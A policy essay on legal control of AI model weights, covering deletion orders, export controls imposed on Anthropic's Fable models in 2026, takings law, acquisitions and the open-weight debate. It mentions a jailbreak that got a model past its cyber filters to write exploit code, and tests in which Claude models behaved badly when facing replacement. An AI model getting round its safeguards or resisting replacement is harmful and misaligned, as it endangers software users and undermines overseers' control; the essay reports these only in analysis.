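An inspector can search the company's storage for a file's hash, a short code calculated from its exact contents. This quickly finds identical copies but misses altered ones, because changing a single weight changes the hash. An inspector can also ask a suspect model hundreds of unusual questions and compare its answers with those recorded from the deleted model. That could expose a company still selling the model under another name, but it would not find a copy stored on a disconnected drive.

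Deletion orders are also hard to enforce against models trained on the deleted model's outputs. The Everalbum order arguably covers such models, because it applies to models developed "in part" from the forbidden data. But an inspector would need complete training records to find them, and the company would have a reason not to keep those records.

Encryption is a better method if the developer uses it from the start. If every stored copy is encrypted and the keys exist only in secure hardware, the developer can make all the copies useless, even ones it has forgotten, by destroying the keys. The inspector then has to check only a few devices instead of thousands of drives. This still wouldn't deal with a copy that someone had decrypted or stolen earlier.

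Treating weights as an asset could make deletion orders easier to enforce, because an owner that keeps a list of copies for its auditors, lenders or insurers can give the same list to an inspector. But few rules require such a list, and an owner that expects a deletion order has a reason not to make one.

### Clearview's settlement

The people who sued Clearview AI got a share of the company's value instead of deletion. Clearview did not have enough money to pay large damages. The company copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police a service that identifies people by their faces. The claimants sued mainly under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data.

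In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that entitles the claimants to 23% of Clearview's value, or about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation of $225 million. They receive the money if Clearview lists on a stock exchange, finds a buyer or liquidates. A court-appointed representative can instead choose to collect 17% of the company's revenue over a limited period.

This settlement may well have been the most money the claimants could get. A large judgment could have bankrupted Clearview, and the photographs might then have gone to auction as 23andMe's genetic data did. But the claimants now benefit if the business they sued succeeds. If Clearview's value rose to $1 billion, their share would be worth $230 million, ignoring dilution. If a regulator made Clearview delete its photographs and models and its value fell to $20 million, their share would be worth $4.6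 million. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement, partly because it did not require Clearview to change how it operates.

The same arrangement would be worse if the model were dangerous. People the model had injured would be paid more if the developer sold it more widely, and the developer could cite their interests when arguing against withdrawing it.

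### Duties to keep a model

The law sometimes requires a company to keep a model. American courts can penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence for a lawsuit. The Everalbum order let the company retain anything it had a legal duty to keep, but required it to describe what it was keeping and why, and to confirm deletion within 30 days after the duty ended.

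Deletion can also destroy evidence useful to the public. Now that Clarifai has deleted its models, outsiders can't test how accurate they were or whether they worked worse for some groups of people. A regulator could avoid this by having an independent expert test a model and record the results before the company deletes it.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving its released models except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement, so the commitment would not override a deletion order. Anthropic made it partly for the models' possible welfare, but also because researchers can learn from old models and some users value particular ones. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models had also behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company hoped that preservation would make retirement less threatening to them.

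Anthropic has said it will try to preserve its models' weights even after it closes, but a bankruptcy trustee would not have to honour a voluntary promise made to no specific party. The trustee could sell the old models, abandon them or delete them. Securing the models would cost far more than storing them. Fifty models of two terabytes each would cost roughly $2,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Five security engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $5 million a year, and a fund earning 4% would need $125 million to pay them indefinitely.

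Anthropic could give that money and a copy of the weights to an independent trust while it is still solvent. If it waited until it was in financial trouble, creditors might persuade a court to reverse the gift. But the trust would be another target for thieves, and it would have no income from the models to pay for better security. A government laboratory could guard the weights more cheaply alongside its other secrets, but then a government would have them.

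## The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

A government can control a model without having a copy of it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The models became available again on 1 July. No American statute requires a licence to release a model, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that has since emerged as "de facto" licensing. Commerce could act within hours because it knew who owned the models, but its legal authority was doubtful. The United States now appears to have no rule specifically on the export of weights.

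### Nineteen days without Fable

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, has filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Soon after the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its filters. When prompted this way, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

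The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers.

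Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two of its models without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that applying the same standard to all developers would stop essentially all new releases.

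On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations on a government list and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

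DW lists the terms in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to important new models, help from its staff and significant computing power. The reported terms mostly concern misuse by customers and set no specific standard for protecting the weights.

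### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

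Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter applied its restrictions to foreigners from every country but cited a rule about military intelligence in only a few, including Russia and China. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control.

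| Target | People affected | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly foreign employees who can reach the files | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Weakest, because export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

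Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and covered their "release" to foreigners. Anthropic understood it to cover all access, so in practice it restricted both the weights and the service. It is difficult to call use of the service a "release" because someone who uses Fable sees only its answers. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

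Commerce could reply that distillation lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which a skilled engineer can partly turn back into source code. Despite that risk, the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison answers Commerce well on the wording of the regulations, but Commerce's argument is stronger as a matter of policy, since Anthropic itself had complained of distillation on a huge scale. However, a measure against distillation would target accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, not every foreign user.

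In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for his evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether he had tested competing models against the same standard.

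Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the courts did not settle the matter. Winning would have been hard, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution.

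Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if Commerce can already regulate remote access, it could extend its control to much of what cloud companies do for foreign customers.

### The repealed rule on weights

Commerce once had a rule designed for weights, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would include the model from the $225 million training run in the earlier example. A company needed a licence to export such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. Commerce would normally refuse a licence unless the destination was among 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

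Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* adds that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones. A closed model would therefore have left the rule's scope once open models overtook it, since its theft would no longer have added much danger. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad. These conditions were the closest thing in American law to a minimum standard for protecting weights.

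In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would repeal the rule and stop enforcing it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, though some later commentary treats it as the repeal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still face some risk, since the government has five years to bring a case.

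When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, an export control on model weights was still legally in place but not enforced. Enforcing it would not have achieved what he wanted, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). This fits with Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which describes a new rule, in force since 19 November, that restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips. The new rule also restricts data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The BIS announcement (2026) discussed remote access to chips and servers but did not mention weights.

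Weights that a developer keeps secret now fall under the general export rules for technology. A company needs a licence to send them to embargoed countries, to certain restricted buyers or for some military uses, and the Commerce Department can impose further restrictions by letter. Otherwise, a developer could probably send frontier weights to a badly protected data centre in a friendly country without a licence. In June the government stopped Canadians from using Fable, but it has no general rule about where Anthropic may store the model's weights.

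### What an owner makes possible

Lutnick needed only one letter because one company controlled access to both models. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Anthropic also had a great deal to lose. A wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and Commerce can bar a company from exporting at all. An export ban would have been the worst of these penalties for a developer that had customers around the world and hoped to sell shares within months. A criminal with a stolen copy has no such business to protect and may be impossible to find.

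Owners also leave records of where their models go. To find copies of Claude, the government could start with Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A merger produces filings, and a lender that takes a model as collateral usually files a public notice, even if it contains little detail. No comparable records exist for a file that people have passed around online.

The government learned about the jailbreak from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, ran Claude on its servers and sold access to it. Amazon therefore had the skill to find a flaw and a reason to care about it. It also makes competing models, which could give it mixed motives. Its report cost it sales of Fable for almost three weeks. A cloud company that expects to lose sales by reporting a flaw to the government may tell only the developer, or search less thoroughly for flaws.

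The possibility of another such letter also pressures developers to cooperate. Ten days before the controls, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the review could last up to 30 days and that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. On the day Mythos returned to some US companies, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

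This description seems fair, since a developer that refuses a review now knows that Commerce can cut off its access to foreign markets the same evening. But an ordinary licensing law would have public criteria. Conner notes that the administration had not released the framework by October, so even the list of models it covered was unclear.

### What an owner can resist

The features that make an owner easy to regulate also make it easy to punish for other reasons. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the motive was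 political, but a secret letter without published criteria makes a political motive hard to rule out. Days before the controls, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with safeguards against favouritism.

Owning model weights gives a company reasons both to obey the government and to resist it. According to the government, Anthropic kept selling Fable after officials asked it to stop. A company with billions in revenue can also afford a long lawsuit, and its property rights give it legal arguments that non-owners lack.

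One of these is a right to a fair procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, because the company had property at stake. Anthropic might have made the same argument about a letter that gave no details of the threat. Trade secrets also count as property, but losing foreign sales for a few weeks is much less serious than having to give up wind farm projects.

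Another argument is that weights are speech, which the First Amendment protects. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing law include protections for speech. When officials license speech in other fields, courts have required clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review. Anthropic got its models back fairly quickly, but it had none of these guarantees.

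### When the government would have to pay

xAI cited *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) against California's disclosure law. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without just compensation covers trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety research on its pesticides in order to sell them. The agency could use that research when it considered competitors' products, and could disclose some of it to the public.

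The Supreme Court reasoned that the central right in a secret is the right to keep others out, which disclosure destroys. Whether Monsanto deserved compensation depended on what the law had promised when it submitted each document:

- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking.
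- Before and after that period, Monsanto had no such guarantee, so it could not claim that disclosure had upset a reasonable expectation.

The Court also refused to block the disclosures, so Monsanto could only seek compensation afterwards. An AI developer could not count on a court to stop the publication of its weights, though a claim for compensation might still make officials hesitate.

A developer would have its best claim to compensation if an agency promised to keep the developer's weights secret and then published them. Compensation normally equals the property's market value. For the model with a two-year life in the earlier valuation example, that would be about $1 billion at launch and $210 million a year later.

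The government would rarely have to pay companies for inspecting their models. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. But the Court also said that the government may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. Congress could therefore make inspection a condition of releasing a powerful model.

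The law limits what the government can demand in exchange for permission to sell a product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop without payment in some years. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that the growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins, a healthy snack, is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for part of the crop, unlike selling dangerous pesticides. Judged by how dangerous the product is, a model that can find and exploit software flaws is more like a pesticide, while a simple chatbot is more like raisins.

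*Horne* confirmed that the government must pay when it takes possession of goods, as it must with land. If officials took every copy of a model, they would very probably owe its full value. It is less clear what they would owe if they took one copy and left the developer with the rest. Federal law lets patent and copyright owners claim compensation when the government uses their work, but it has no equivalent for trade secrets. Courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained, so an agency that kept its copy secret might owe only a licence fee, even if the model was extremely useful to it.

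Owners most often lose compensation claims when the government restricts the use or sale of their property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a ban on selling eagle feathers that traders had acquired legally, partly because the traders could still keep and display them. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an appeals court denied compensation to a company that lost its permits to import rifles, because it had no property right to import them. Exporting a model is likewise a privilege rather than a property right.

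For less clear cases, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In June Anthropic kept its weights and lost 19 days of sales. A model earning $4 billion a year would lose about $208 million in that time, or 5% of its annual revenue. Courts have refused compensation to owners whose land lost three-quarters of its value, so Anthropic would almost certainly have lost a claim under this test.

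A longer ban would be harder to judge, because models age so quickly. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, since the land would recover its value when the freeze ended. A model whose value halves every six months would keep only about 2.5% of its value after 32 months:

(1/2)^(32/6) ≈ 0.025

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court wrote that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should know that new regulations might make their property worthless. A developer could fairly say that a temporary ban had destroyed its property, but a developer of dangerous technology would find it especially hard to claim that the ban was a surprise.

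Customers would do no better. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, which left a buyer without steel it had contracted to buy cheaply. The Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract, not taken it. A court would probably have treated Legion's contract with Anthropic the same way.

### China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus

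Governments can also stop a model from changing owners by reviewing foreign purchases of the company that owns it. The most relevant case so far is from China and involves Manus, an AI agent company whose founders started it there before moving its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the press reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April, the Chinese body that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. Meta, which had already begun to absorb the business, maintained that the deal was lawful.

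Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved abroad, because its founders were Chinese citizens and part of its technology came from China. China was probably trying to keep engineers and know-how more than weights, since Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude. Cancelling a purchase can return the shares and the money, but Meta's staff would still know what they had learned about Manus's methods. If Meta had received any weights or code, regulators would also have to prove that every copy was gone.

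The American equivalent is CFIUS, which cleared the sale of the battery maker A123 to a Chinese buyer. The president can block a foreign purchase on its advice or undo a completed one. In 2020 the Chinese company Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr, which it had bought years earlier, after CFIUS raised concerns, reportedly about users' personal data. A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review minority investments that give a foreign investor non-public technical information about a critical technology.

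CFIUS's authority depends partly on export law, because the lists of items that need an export licence largely define "critical technologies". While Commerce's rule on weights was in force, a developer of a large closed model could count as a critical technology business because of its weights alone. The rule's repeal probably ended that, although CFIUS can still review any purchase that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business.

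A foreign company might avoid CFIUS review by licensing a developer's models and hiring its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection, because CFIUS might then have no acquisition to review. The remaining check would be export law, which now requires no export licence for most friendly countries unless the Commerce Department learns of the deal in time to send a letter requiring one.

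## Companies that publish their weights

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because Anthropic alone controlled access to it. Meta, the Chinese start-up Moonshot and several other capable developers have given up that control over some of their models by letting anyone download the weights. A company that does this may earn its money from something other than the weights, or may publish only the models that matter less to its business, so these releases don't necessarily contradict the view that owners guard what is valuable.

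### Meta's changes of policy

Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising. After its first LLaMA model leaked, the company published Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024, according to a timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). Llama 2 would have been hard to sell. SemiAnalysis gives it a combined score of about 40 on four tests, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 was much more competitive. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that it matched a level first reached by a closed model only 71 days earlier.

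Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not rely on selling access to models for income. He also doubted that secrecy offered much protection, since foreign spies could fairly easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive.

A year later he was more cautious. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though Fortune (2026) reports that the company hoped to open later versions.

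Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. In October it published the weights of a much larger model, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

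The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). If he is right, Meta published it only after launching two newer models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. A company loses little by giving away a model it has replaced, so this release would fit the view that companies guard their most valuable weights.

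### Why a company gives a model away

Moonshot is a harder case because Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026, was its best model. But Moonshot did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to use the model. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new users for this reason. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing weights lets a developer use chips that other companies have already bought, which is especially attractive in China because of American export controls.

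Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成* reports that hosts such as Together AI and DigitalOcean copy K3 to their own servers, sell access to it and pay the computing costs themselves. Moonshot's licence gives it a way to ask for a share of the revenue. According to Willison (2026), a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any 12 months. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, though the talks were at an early stage in August.

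An example shows why a shortage of chips matters. Suppose customers would spend $1 billion a year on a model, and its developer keeps half the revenue from its own sales after computing costs. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses some customers to other companies that host the model. It receives 30% of the revenue from half of those companies' sales and nothing from the rest.

| | Income if the weights stay secret | Income if it publishes |
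|---|---|---|
| Developer with chips to serve $200 million of sales, falling to $150 million if it publishes | $100 million | $203 million |
| Developer with chips to serve all $1 billion, falling to $400 million if it publishes | $500 million | $290 million |

The first developer doubles its income by publishing, while the second loses $210 million. Neither figure includes harm to outsiders, so a developer could profit from publishing a dangerous model.

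A developer can also use other companies' chips without publishing its model, as Anthropic does by supplying Claude to Amazon under contract. A less famous developer may find it harder to get such a contract. If it publishes first, hosts can start selling the model without negotiating, and the model's popularity then gives the developer something to bargain with.

Meta has plenty of chips, so its motives differ from those of companies that are short of them. A company that uses models mainly to improve its own products benefits when models become cheap, and free weights pressure rivals to charge less for their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model at 60% of the price. Outside programmers also write tools and improvements for a model they can download, and its developer can use some of that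 work.

Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Open release could set Meta apart from those rivals and help it win government support.

Companies also publish weights to help with recruitment. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2024 that people want to work on widely used open systems, and that this helped Meta hire. Publishing weights was evidently not enough by itself. *Life After Llama* describes how in 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, brought in its co-founder to run Meta's AI work, and offered other recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

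### What investors in Zhipu and MiniMax bought

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Both had published the weights of strong language models. At its offer price, each company was worth roughly $6.5 billion, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day. Investors could not have been paying for exclusive control of those weights, because anyone could already download them.

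The two prospectuses show that both companies earned most of their revenue from services or consumer products. Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own systems, a service that a customer may need even if the weights are free. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from consumer products, such as the Talkie chatbot app and the Hailuo video generator. Both companies spent far more on research than they earned. In 2024, Zhipu spent about seven times its revenue on research, mostly on computing.

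These valuations suggest that investors were paying mainly for customers, staff and the ability to train better models. However, MiniMax kept its video models closed, so part of its value may have come from secret weights. Investors may also have expected both companies to publish less once they had enough customers.

Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights secret, was worth over a hundred times as much as the two companies combined when it listed in November. Anthropic also has much more revenue and computing power, so the comparison can't show how much secrecy adds to a company's value. But Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed suggests that exclusive control is worth more to a company whose model is among the best.

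### How far behind open models are

Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first publicly available closed model that matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends partly on its date.

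Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

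| Comparison | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The two cybersecurity estimates used different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has widened since July. All four estimates compare open models only with released closed models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer.

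A six-month gap gives defenders some time to fix the flaws that closed models can already find, but it does not make open models harmless. Firefox's programmers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to write working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What the owner can no longer do

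If GLM-5.3 proved more dangerous than expected, Zhipu could stop offering downloads but could not recall copies people had already downloaded, even if a court ordered it to delete the model. Zhipu has also given up trade secret protection for the weights by publishing them.

Running a large model still takes expensive equipment. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open licence doesn't help people who lack the computing power, data and skills to use a model. But the equipment is getting easier to obtain. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Its 816 billion weights would fit in that memory if each took up one byte. Nobody can monitor what a person does with a model at home, although a host that sells access can still watch for misuse.

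The developer also loses control over safeguards. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would have to work without Meta's own filters, but someone with the weights can undo this by training the model further.

Some open models have weak safeguards from the start. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. The US government's test centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

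A licence can forbid misuse, but to enforce it the developer has to find whoever broke it and win in court. Lambert writes that almost nobody obeys terms that require products to display a model's name, and that Meta's complicated new licence has not been tested in court. Large hosts are more likely to comply because they are easy to find and have a lot to lose. If they sign contracts with Moonshot, American courts will also have more power over the Chinese company. Interconnected summarises this as "with revenue comes regulability". A criminal who downloads K3 anonymously would not sign such a contract.

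### The dispute over open release

Kimi K3's success led some American officials to consider banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, more than 200 organisations, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, defended open release in Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

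The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower prices and let customers adapt a model without depending on one supplier. They also think openness can improve safety, because many researchers can look for flaws and defenders can use models as capable as the attackers'. Closed models can be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

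In August Zuckerberg also warned that if a few companies or governments control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Open weights do make it harder for one company to cut people off, as Fable's foreign users were cut off in June. They do less to spread the ability to build new models, because training still takes a lot of money and many chips.

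Amodei had already answered the letter on 27 July, in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, and that the most dangerous foreign model might be one a government trains in secret. He preferred tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

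He disagreed with the signatories mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. This is a strong objection to publishing a model with that ability. The objection is weaker for software, where defenders can use the same model to find flaws and sometimes fix them within days.

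Both sides have money at stake. Cloud companies and Nvidia earn more when customers run open models, and Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models could benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI warned policymakers about the risks of open weights that same week, then signed the letter.

Outside inspection has real but limited benefits. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings, which they usually can't do through an API. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the full information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. An inspector may therefore learn how a model behaves without being able to check whether its developer obtained the data legally. If the inspector finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but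 can't make anyone use it.

The signatories want rules tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Such rules work better for a closed model, which its owner can withdraw after the first harm, than for an open one. Amodei's proposal to test models before release deals with this problem, but a test required only by American law would not have covered Kimi K3. He acknowledges that testing would only work if it were global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.
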